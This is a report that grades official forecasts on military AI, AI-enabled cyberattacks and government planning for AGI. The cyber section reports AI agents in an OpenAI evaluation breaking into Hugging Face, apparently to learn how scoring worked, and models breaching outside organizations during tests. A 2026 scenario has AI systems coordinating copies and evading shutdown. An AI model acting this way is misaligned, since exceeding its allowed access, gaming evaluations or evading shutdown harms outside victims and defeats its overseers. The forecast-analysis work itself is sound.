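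Cukor's hope for productivity now looks far too modest. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) compares today's 18th Airborne Corps with the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war (see table), and the difference would be a hundredfold gain in productivity. Better sensors and faster networks must explain some of it, and the comparison covers only how many targets the staff produce, not how many are correct.

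Google was Maven's first big industrial partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The software company Palantir took over and built a platform that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. It outlines possible targets in yellow and friendly forces in blue, and suggests which weapon to use. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a 2024 contract would bring the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands. The United States then went to war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Tom's Hardware reported only 20,000 "active users" in March, so the Pentagon may be counting everyone with an account.

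Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In Iraq in 2003, before Maven existed, American-led air forces hit almost 20,000 aim points in about a month, although one target can have several aim points. If all these figures are roughly right, AI has so far done more to reduce the number of staff the Pentagon needs than to increase the number of strikes.

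Having fewer staff also leaves less time to check each target. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency then ran Maven, said the program could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Twenty people dividing those recommendations equally would have 72 seconds to check each one.

In Gaza, Israeli officers may have had less time than that. The Israeli military has acknowledged a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said it produced 100 new targets a day during the war of May 2021, whereas analysts had previously produced about 50 a year. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported on a second system, Lavender, which scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 of them. The officers said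 they often spent about 20 seconds checking a name, though they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described its software as a tool for cross-checking intelligence.

Robert Work expected machines to help people make faster and better decisions. The decisions are clearly faster, but no government has published the evidence that would show whether they are better, such as the share of AI-recommended targets that turned out to be wrong.

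### Drones and terminal guidance

Small drones have been as lethal in Ukraine as Work expected, but most of them have little or no AI. The most common kind is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into its target using its camera. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, that drones of all kinds carry out about 95 percent of battlefield strikes. Ukrainian authorities put the country's drone output for 2025 at about 4.5 million, according to Info.sk's *Fedorov ohlásil revolúciu vo vojne* (2026).

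AI usually steers the drone at the end of its flight. The pilot flies within sight of a target and marks it on the screen, and software then tracks the target in the camera image and guides the drone to it. Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that cut the radio link within 200 to 300 metres, but software that can lock on from a kilometre away lets the drone continue without the link. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module containing the camera, computer and software for $50 to $100.

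The best-known figures on guidance of this kind come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, a Washington think tank. She found that it raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a unit needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The numbers are consistent, since a 10–20 percent hit rate implies five to ten drones per hit. But she drew on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with companies that make drones and guidance software, not controlled tests, and both groups have reasons to want the technology to look good. Highly skilled pilots also gain less, because they already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time. Guidance would make them only about one and a half to three times as effective. Nor does the software guarantee that a drone that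 reaches a tank will hit a weak spot.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, and called the result "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That figure is too high, because if half the drones in a fleet become three or four times as likely to hit, the fleet becomes only 2 to 2.5 times as effective. The rest of the increase would have to come from building more drones.

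The Ukrainian government has not said what share it reached. It did buy a rival product, the fibre-optic drone, which unrolls a thin cable behind it and so has no radio signal to jam. The defence ministry received 374,000 in 2025, according to *Defense Ministry updates procurement mechanism for fiber-optic drones* (2026), and almost as many again by April 2026. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that they now make up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses. Many units have thus dealt with jamming by keeping a person in control through a cable, which hardly anyone had forecast in 2016.

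More independent drones have begun to appear at ranges too long for a cable. Teslova (2026) reports in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* that experts told the BBC Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards an area more than 100 miles away and let software find Russian vehicles there. If this is accurate, Cukor's statement that AI would not be selecting targets no longer holds. A National Guard programmer quoted by Euromaidan Press in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* was more cautious about drones in general, saying that they had "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and final guidance, but were not yet independent killer robots.

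### Swarms and Replicator

The Pentagon came closest to a dated forecast with its Replicator initiative, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced on 28 August 2023. She aimed to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems, in the air, at sea and elsewhere, within 18 to 24 months. The systems had to be "attritable", meaning that commanders could accept losing them. Hicks wanted them to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops, and officials said the plan drew on lessons from Ukraine.

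Officials repeated the forecast as the deadline approached. In August 2024 Hicks said the Pentagon was on track to meet it (Department of Defense, *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation, Hicks Says*, 2024). That December, Aditi Kumar of the Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the program, still expected thousands of drones by July 2025 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*, 2024).

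In August 2025, T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase of Replicator until earlier that summer, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and had thousands more on contract (DefenseScoop, *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative*, 2025). The exact number is secret. Allen counted this as a success (Maher, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, 2025), and other supporters argued that Replicator's real purpose was to make the Pentagon buy things faster (The Washington Times, 2025). The forecast was wrong by the stricter test that Hicks had proposed in an interview with a16z, an investment firm, where she said the first measure was whether the Pentagon fielded thousands of drones, in several domains, on time.

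Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst outside the Pentagon, made a more accurate forecast than its officials. He told Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's purchasing system was "simply not capable" of meeting Replicator's timetable except in very limited circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) quotes his testimony. The drones existed, and one of the first that officials chose, the Switchblade 600, was already in production. The officials overestimated their own department more than the technology, as with NSCAI's target of an "AI-ready" Pentagon by 2025.

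Drones form a swarm only when they coordinate with one another, however many are launched. Hundreds of Hornets launched at one area, for example, would have to divide up the targets among themselves. The Congressional Research Service thought that swarming would probably need further advances in AI or communications, and CSIS found only small experiments with it in Ukraine. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) mentions a British deal for Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI swarms, so their builders still regard them as a future product. Work's forecast of networked autonomous weapons had no date, and its outcome remains open.

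### Language models in staff and intelligence work

Robert Work's five areas included learning machines, but the Pentagon's first big project trained them to analyze images. Few officials expected software that could draft an order or summarize reports. Even the National Security Commission on AI, writing after GPT-3's release, mostly predicted better translation.

The Pentagon adopted language models quickly once they were available. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that December it launched its GenAI.mil chatbots. Language models also became part of targeting. Maven uses Anthropic's Claude, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). By then the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, after a months-long dispute over the limits the company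 puts on its model. Planners in 2016 had not prepared for a private company's terms of use to become a problem during a war.

It is hard to judge how much these models help, because officials publish user numbers more readily than results. CSIS reported that AI in Ukraine had replaced 99 percent of human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text. One system, Griselda, goes through group chats and intercepted Russian messages. But picking out the relevant messages is only the first part of an analyst's job. Whitworth expected Maven to start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, according to an article reposted by SoylentNews (2026). Only people with access to the system can check this forecast.

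### Who led, and what slowed them down

Many in the Pentagon assumed that the richest military would lead. *Centaur Army* (Freedberg, 2015) described the Third Offset as relying on America's people, the one advantage that China couldn't copy or steal. "Centaur" is a chess term for a human and a computer playing as a team.

This was wrong for small drones. Ukrainian soldiers flew Chinese DJI Mavics, which anyone can buy, and workshops built FPV drones from commercial parts and free autopilot software. The American company Skydio had designed its X2 drone to U.S. military requirements from the early 2010s, for places like Afghanistan where enemies did little jamming. Its fixed radio frequencies made it easy to jam in Ukraine. Skydio's staff visited the country more than 30 times before they had a replacement that worked well.

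Wealth still helped in finding targets, where rich countries led. A system like Maven needs satellites, secure data centres and years of funding, and no poor country has built an equivalent. Ukraine, fighting for survival, led in hitting targets cheaply, but its drones also depend on foreign funding. Charter97's *Украина задействует на передовой в два раза больше FPV-дронов, чем Россия* (2026) reports that The Times linked the surge in Ukrainian drone purchases to European funding, which had replaced American support.

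The Pentagon's outside advisers expected problems with trust and testing to slow military AI. The Defense Science Board stressed trust in a 2016 study of autonomy, and JASON, the group of academic scientists, warned in January 2017 that deep learning was weak on the "ilities", such as reliability and maintainability. The delays came largely from money, purchasing rules and supplies. *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported one such delay to Project Maven, which was due to become a permanent budget item only in September 2026, nine years after its first use. Pentagon officials now name secure computing power as one of their biggest problems, since they can't train models on secret data in commercial data centres. In Ukraine, the price of fibre-optic cable has swung by a factor of two to six, which disrupted contracts. Jamming there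 mostly sped up the use of autonomy, because it gave both armies a reason to let machines steer themselves.

Ukraine's purchasing shows how much of this was avoidable. The defence ministry ranks drones by their combat results, and units can order their own from an online marketplace with an average delivery time of nine days, according to *Defence Ministry contracts over UAH 333 billion worth of drones* (2026). That is far shorter than two years, although the Pentagon can't simply copy a country at war.

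The advisers were still partly right about trust. Ukrainian officers leave the decision to attack to humans, and an expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a fully autonomous drone sent 200 kilometres could make an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. Testing may also have slowed American programs less because officials did less of it, which can get weapons to the front sooner but leave their faults undiscovered. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute cited by SoylentNews, found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office.

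### Artillery, mass and production

A sceptic can argue that AI has changed war much less than drones have, and that drones matter mainly because there are millions of them. Ukraine planned to build seven million in 2026. Oleksandr Syrskyi, its commander-in-chief, says drones spot and destroy any concentration of armour long before it reaches the front, so both armies advance on foot, as in the First World War. Drones with cameras and explosives, in such large numbers, would have that effect without any AI.

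Older weapons also keep improving by ordinary means. Militarnyi's *Researchers: Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers attribute the greater accuracy to modernized satellite navigation. Ukrainian commanders use small drones to wear down the defences around important targets before artillery makes the decisive strike. Fedorov's 95 percent is consistent with this, because he counted strikes, and a heavy bomb does far more damage than an FPV drone.

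The best reply is that AI makes large numbers of drones more effective. If a guidance module costing $50 to $100 triples a drone's hit rate, adding one to every drone is worth as much as tripling production, and Ukraine needed a year and a great deal of money just to double its output. But many units chose cable instead, which suggests that the modules are either in short supply or less effective at the front than their makers say. The public evidence doesn't show which. The case for AI is stronger behind the lines. The Hornet strikes threaten roads that Russian supply trucks used to travel safely, and the staff savings from Maven would be large even if the real figure were a tenth of the reported one.

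Stanley has good reason to praise Maven, but he accepts part of the sceptics' argument. After describing the 13,000 strikes on Iran, he asked whether American supply chains could support that kind of fighting for months or years. He said the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars last, and his office is now trying to connect its data on supplies, from the factory onwards, to prepare for fights of 90, 120 and 180 days.

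## Short-range government forecasts after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

Most official forecasts about AI in war had no dates. After ChatGPT, British officials began publishing AI forecasts that looked only one to four years ahead, many with probabilities. The periods covered by most of these forecasts have ended or soon will.

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, from October 2023, reported that progress since 2020 had greatly outpaced expert expectations and that there was no agreed way to compare AI models. It therefore looked no further than 2025. Some later documents also state likelihoods, while others set out scenarios or measure a trend.

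Short-range forecasts are easier to get right as well as easier to check. A forecaster looking twenty years ahead has to guess at inventions, but one looking eighteen months ahead can mostly assume that existing methods will keep improving. A good record at this range therefore isn't directly comparable to that of *Global Trends*.

### Scoring a probability

British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale, the "probability yardstick", to link words to ranges of probability. The last two columns of the table show a forecast's score if the event happens and if it doesn't, calculated from the midpoint of each range.

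| Term | Range | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 0.001 | 0.95 |

These are Brier scores, a measure the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Each score is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If "unlikely" means 0.3, the forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, so a higher average is worse than having no opinion.

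Forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Events given a 30 percent chance should happen three times in ten, and each time one does, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0.49.

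### The risk paper of October 2023

The British government released its risk paper on 25 October 2023, a week before it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government said the paper drew partly on intelligence assessments. It came with a longer discussion paper, reviewed by outside experts including Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan. The UK government (2023) said the discussion paper did not represent its policy.

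| Claim, to 2025 unless stated | Likelihood given | Outcome | Grade or score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress will slow | Unlikely | It didn't slow | 0.09 |
| Open-source models will overtake the best commercial ones | Highly unlikely | DeepSeek's R1 came close in January 2025 | 0.02 |
| Generative AI will fully automate hacking | Unlikely | No public case | 0.09 |
| Larger, better language models will appear | Almost certain | They did | 0.001 |
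| The need for physical supplies will still hinder sophisticated attacks by terrorists using AI | Almost certain | No publicly known attack of this kind | 0.001 |
| Political risks will become as significant as digital ones | None | No common measure exists | Too vague |
| Synthetic media could make up a large proportion of online content by 2026 | None | About half of new web articles by late 2024, on an estimate by the marketing firm Graphite | Too vague |

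The five claims with probabilities have an average score of 0.04, which is very good. But if the probabilities were right and the events independent, all five would turn out as expected about 40 percent of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of skill. The claim about larger language models was also a fairly safe prediction in 2023, when several companies were openly building them.

The officials' broader forecast also held up. They expected generative AI to amplify existing dangers more than create new ones, and crime and hacking to be the most serious through 2025. Impersonating colleagues to steal money was an existing kind of fraud, but in early 2024 fraudsters did it with deepfakes on a video call and took about $25 million from Arup, a British engineering firm.

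The risk paper was weakest on AI systems that act by themselves. It mentioned unpredictable behavior but was mostly about what criminals, terrorists and other people might do with the technology. The accompanying discussion paper covered loss of control, but without dated probabilities like those in the risk paper.

### The Lords committee's three-year outlook

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. The committee is part of Parliament and doesn't speak for the government. It set out to examine how language models were likely to develop over the next three years, so its outlook runs until February 2027.

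The peers expected language models to bring changes comparable to the invention of the internet, which is too vague to grade. Their security forecast was more useful. They thought the most immediate danger was that AI would make existing crimes easier, rather than create new kinds. That was right for the first two years but has looked less complete since the summer of 2026, when AI agents carried out attacks that no criminal had ordered.

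The committee also judged that threats to humanity's survival would almost certainly not materialize within three years, and were highly unlikely to within ten. The three-year forecast has held so far. If the committee meant "highly unlikely" as intelligence analysts do, it was allowing a 10 to 20 percent chance of such a disaster within a decade, which fits poorly with its advice. Antoniou (2024), in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*, summarizes the committee's view as being that the government was putting too much emphasis on safety and risked missing opportunities.

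### The cyber centre's two assessments

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, has published the most carefully worded of these forecasts. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) covered the next two years. NCSC analysts judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks, mainly by improving techniques that hackers already used. They also estimated who would gain, and at which stage of an attack.

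| Stage | Highly capable states | Other states, organized criminals, firms selling to states | Novice hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate gain | Moderate gain | Gain |
| Deceiving people and stealing passwords | Gain | Gain | Significant gain, from a low base |
| Building malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of a gain | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
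| Stealing data | Gain | Gain | Gain |

In this scale a "moderate gain" is smaller than a "gain". The table is more informative than a single judgment about "the threat", because companies could see from it that they should worry first about convincing fake emails. The table was right about novices. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal with little technical skill had used Claude to build ransomware and was selling it to others. The analysts had also called it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools, though this seller wasn't very capable.

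The row about moving through networks was wrong for highly capable states by late 2025, when Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude for that stage and most others. It gets no Brier score because NCSC's analysts gave no probability for it. They had assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which they took to include AGI, and had warned that a breakthrough would change the assessment. Ordinary improvements in language models made the forecast wrong without one.

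The analysts' headline judgment is hard to check because attacks can increase for many reasons besides AI. Attacks did become more serious, and NCSC counted 204 of national significance in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. The analysts had written in advance that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that hackers were using AI effectively. But the hackers who stopped Marks & Spencer's online sales in 2025 got in by impersonating people, as criminals did long before generative AI. A better test would have compared groups known to use AI with similar groups that didn't.

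The second assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, followed in May 2025. The analysts dropped the earlier assumption that there would be no breakthrough and wrote that "technical surprise is likely".

| Judgment, to 2027 | Likelihood | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The most significant development will come from AI that helps find and exploit software flaws | Highly likely | Right so far |
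| AI hacking tools will reach a wider range of states and other groups | Highly likely | Right so far |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | Not close |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or don't change | Realistic possibility | No grade unless the condition holds |
| Attackers will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Depends on the definition |

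NCSC's most accurate forecast was about software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing, and Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. NCSC was less accurate about who would have the best tools. It expected that in the near term only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations, and that most other groups would adapt commercial or open-source models. A year later the most capable publicly known hacking systems belonged to two private companies.

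### Were fully automated attacks unlikely?

The NCSC wrote that the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027" and that skilled attackers would need to remain "in the loop".

The deadline "to 2027" could mean until 1 January 2027 or until the end of that year. In their first assessment, the analysts used "to 2025" and "over the next two years" for the same period, which began in January 2024 and lasted until about the end of 2025. By that usage, the later forecast runs until about the end of 2027. The October 2023 risk paper used "to 2025" more narrowly, since it also referred to "the next 18 months", which would end in April 2025.

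The main test of the NCSC's forecast so far is a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to target about 30 organizations and succeeded against a few. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign. People chose the targets and approved a handful of important steps, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. The campaign wasn't fully automated, but it was much more automated than most experts expected within months of the forecast.

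In 2026 the clearest cases came from the AI companies' own tests. In July, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigators reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. People had started these evaluations but hadn't directed the attacks on outsiders.

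Models have also carried out long attacks in simulations. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a version of Mythos completed all of AISI's attack simulations. Simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones, so this is weaker evidence about what hackers could do to a bank.

| What counts as the event | Has it happened? | Brier score at 0.3 |
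|---|---|---|
| A hostile state or criminal group carries out an advanced attack with no human decisions after the start | No public case | 0.09, if none occurs by the deadline |
| AI does most of the work and people approve the main steps | Yes, in 2025 | 0.49 |
| A model completes a long attack on a simulated network by itself | Yes, in 2026 | 0.49 |
| AI agents break into a real organization without a person directing the attack | Yes, in July 2026 | 0.49 |

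The espionage campaign is the wrong test of the NCSC's assessment, even though it got the most attention. People remained in the loop, as the NCSC had forecast. The simulations are also inadequate tests, because the assessment was about threats to real systems.

The Hugging Face attack makes the forecast difficult to grade. NCSC was assessing what hostile groups would do, and neither OpenAI nor its agents were a hostile group. However, the analysts wrote about the "development" of such attacks, not only their use, and their reasoning was that skilled people would have to take part. The July attack undermined that reasoning for the most capable models. The fairest grade is that the forecast is still open as a claim about hostile groups but looks wrong as a claim about what the technology can do. A grader who doubts that the July attack was "advanced" could reasonably leave both claims open.

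Secrecy is another problem because victims may never learn how much of an attack was automated. The NCSC could have avoided most of the argument by defining "fully automated" and saying whether attacks during tests counted. The definition could have required, for example, that no human make a decision between choosing the target and stealing the data.

### Measured trends in hacking ability

AISI measures hacking ability instead of asking experts about it. The institute tested more than 30 leading models between November 2023 and December 2025, when it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Before that report, it had mostly shared its results with the government and AI companies.

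Its main measure is a time horizon like METR's, also based on how long tasks take human experts, but for cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. AISI's headline figure uses an 80 percent success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The limit matters because a model with more tokens can try more approaches. Plotting leading models' horizons against time gives a doubling time.

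In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, as it explained that May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over two years, doubling every eight months makes the horizon 8 times as long, while doubling every 4.7 months makes it about 34 times as long. A bank that planned its defences on the November estimate would have expected far less capable attackers than one that used the February estimate.

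Some of the difference may come from the choice of starting date. The February estimate covers the period since late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, with ten professional security experts, in which capabilities doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. The figure since 2019 includes the slower early years, so it understates the recent pace.

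Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either AISI trend implied. The institute couldn't tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump. Epoch AI's evidence points to some of both. On an index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, Epoch found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Models from two companies beat the trend, which suggests that progress had sped up generally, but Mythos Preview's larger lead suggests that Anthropic had also made an unusual advance with that model.

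The measurement is another possible cause. Once a model solves nearly everything in a test suite, its estimated horizon depends on a few very long tasks, so a small change in results can move the estimate a lot. Harder tasks would help, but someone has to build them and find experts who can be timed doing them.

AISI presents its trend as a description of past progress, not a prediction, so this report does not grade the eight-month figure. Anyone who extrapolated from it was wrong within half a year. But the institute noticed and published the change quickly, which an office that updates its outlook every four or five years could not have done.

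### The scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, consulted more than 70 experts in 2023 and wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is dated January 2024, but the office did not publish it until April 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 and several generations of other models had come out.

The office started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Its staff removed the implausible ones until 13 were left, and the experts voted for the final five. Each scenario has a score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each uncertainty.

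| 2024 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation | Closest 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Take-Off, in part |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Transformation Economy |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Open Frontier |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Take-Off |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Slow Burn |

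Late 2026 most resembles the "Wild West" scenario, in which many groups, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable AI systems, and tools for malicious use spread. A reasonable scoring of late 2026 is 4 for capability, 3 for access, 2 for safety, 3 for use and 2 for cooperation. Access gets a middling score because the best models are closed but open-weight models trail them by only months. These scores differ from those of the "Wild West" by a total of 3 points, and from those of the next closest scenarios by 6. The scoring is subjective, but moving any one score by a point would not change which scenario is closest.

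"Knife's Edge" is the next best match for what has happened, because its AI systems have capabilities too general for anyone to test across all their uses. But it also assumes that AI is embedded throughout the economy. According to the Government Office for Science, only about a quarter of British firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms used it. "AI Disappoints" is the furthest from what has happened.

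The office replaced the set in June 2026. It added a sixth uncertainty, job losses, and a more hopeful scenario called Augmented Growth, in which AI mainly helps workers and allied countries agree on shared safety standards even as strategic rivalry continues. Across the five new scenarios, AI progress slows, continues or takes off. In Open Frontier, the successor to the "Wild West", people occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then coordinate large numbers of copies and evade shutdown. A month after publication, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in a coordinated group. Open Frontier also assumes that progress slows after 2028, which nobody can check yet.

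The paths are less distinct than their names suggest. The office reports that the length of software tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which works out to a doubling about every three months. Elsewhere in the document, it gives the doubling time as about seven months. In the "continued" path, AI in 2030 handles tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer. A working month is about 14 times as long as 12 hours, so models would reach that length in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one. The office warns that these tests don't measure messier work, which is a good reason for caution, but planners still can't tell from the name "continued" which trend that path assumes.

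The office calls the scenarios tools for testing policies and doesn't estimate how likely each one is, so they can't be right or wrong. The health department used the three new scenarios with the most capable AI to look for weaknesses in its plans for hospitals and social care.

### The International AI Safety Reports

The widest official range comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs and about 100 experts write, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries. The first full edition, in January 2025, described possible progress over the coming months and years as anything from slow to extremely rapid. Its most specific projection was that, if trends continued, some models in late 2026 would use about 100 times as much training compute as the largest models of 2023, rising to 10,000 times by 2030. Companies no longer publish the numbers needed to check the 2026 projection.

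The second edition, in February 2026, considered it plausible that by 2030 progress could level off because of a shortage of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. On current trends, it expected AI by 2030 to complete well-defined software tasks that take a person several days. That forecast already looks cautious, because METR's horizon at 80 percent success reached about 4 hours in early 2026, and two more doublings would make it two working days. Even at seven months per doubling, that would take until the spring of 2027.

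The wide range probably reflected the uncertainty of early 2026 better than a narrow forecast would have, since AISI had just nearly halved its own estimate of the doubling time. The range is easy to criticize because almost any future would fit inside it, but it is tied to causes that officials can monitor, such as electricity supply and the share of AI research that AI does itself.

Planners need some idea of the odds, which neither edition provides. Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of damage if AI progress accelerated sharply. It is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 5 percent, so a planner only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure. The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. NCSC's analysts faced much the same uncertainty about automated attacks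 and still wrote "unlikely". Their estimate may prove wrong, but a company could use it to decide how much to spend on defence.

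## How governments came to plan for AGI, 2016 to 2026

Governments' preparations for AGI show what officials expected, even when they gave no probabilities. In 2016 the White House said general AI was at least decades away, and hardly anyone in government was responsible for it. By the end of 2026 Congress had ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to study AGI, and the president was calling all AI "super intelligence".

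Governments can mention AGI without acting on it, so the table separates four levels of commitment: mentioning AGI, stating a concern about it, giving somebody a duty, and spending money. It gives the highest level each step reached, counting only what dealt with AGI or with human control over very capable AI.

| Date | Step | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | House of Lords report on AI | Mention |
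| September 2021 | UK National AI Strategy | Assigned duty |
| April 2023 | Chinese Politburo's statement on "general" AI | Stated concern, if it meant AGI |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit and Britain's AI Safety Institute | Money spent |
| November 2024 | US advisers' call for a "Manhattan Project-like" program | Stated concern; Congress did not fund it |
| May 2025 | Ursula von der Leyen's claim about human reasoning | Mention |
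| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | None |
| December 2025 | Pentagon steering committee | Assigned duty |
| September 2026 | US order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" | None, despite the name |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Voluntary duties for companies |
| October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Assigned duty, mostly about incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen | Stated concern |

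### Britain and China, 2018 to 2023

*AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, shows how British politicians thought about AI early in this period. The Lords had asked the committee to consider AI's economic, ethical and social effects, and it wrote almost entirely about narrow systems. It explained the term "general AI" but did not treat it as a problem to prepare for.

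Three years later, the UK government wrote in its national strategy that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, meaning the risk from a system whose aims differ from what people want. Few governments had put anything like this in an official document. The Office for AI, a small policy unit, was to coordinate work across departments on assessing long-term risks, including whether the government had enough technical expertise. Officials also promised to monitor AI progress more precisely and to treat "more general AI" as a top-level security issue. They gave no budget or deadline for any of this. Yet the government overlooked GPT-3 in the strategy, though it was the best sign at the time that AI was becoming more general.

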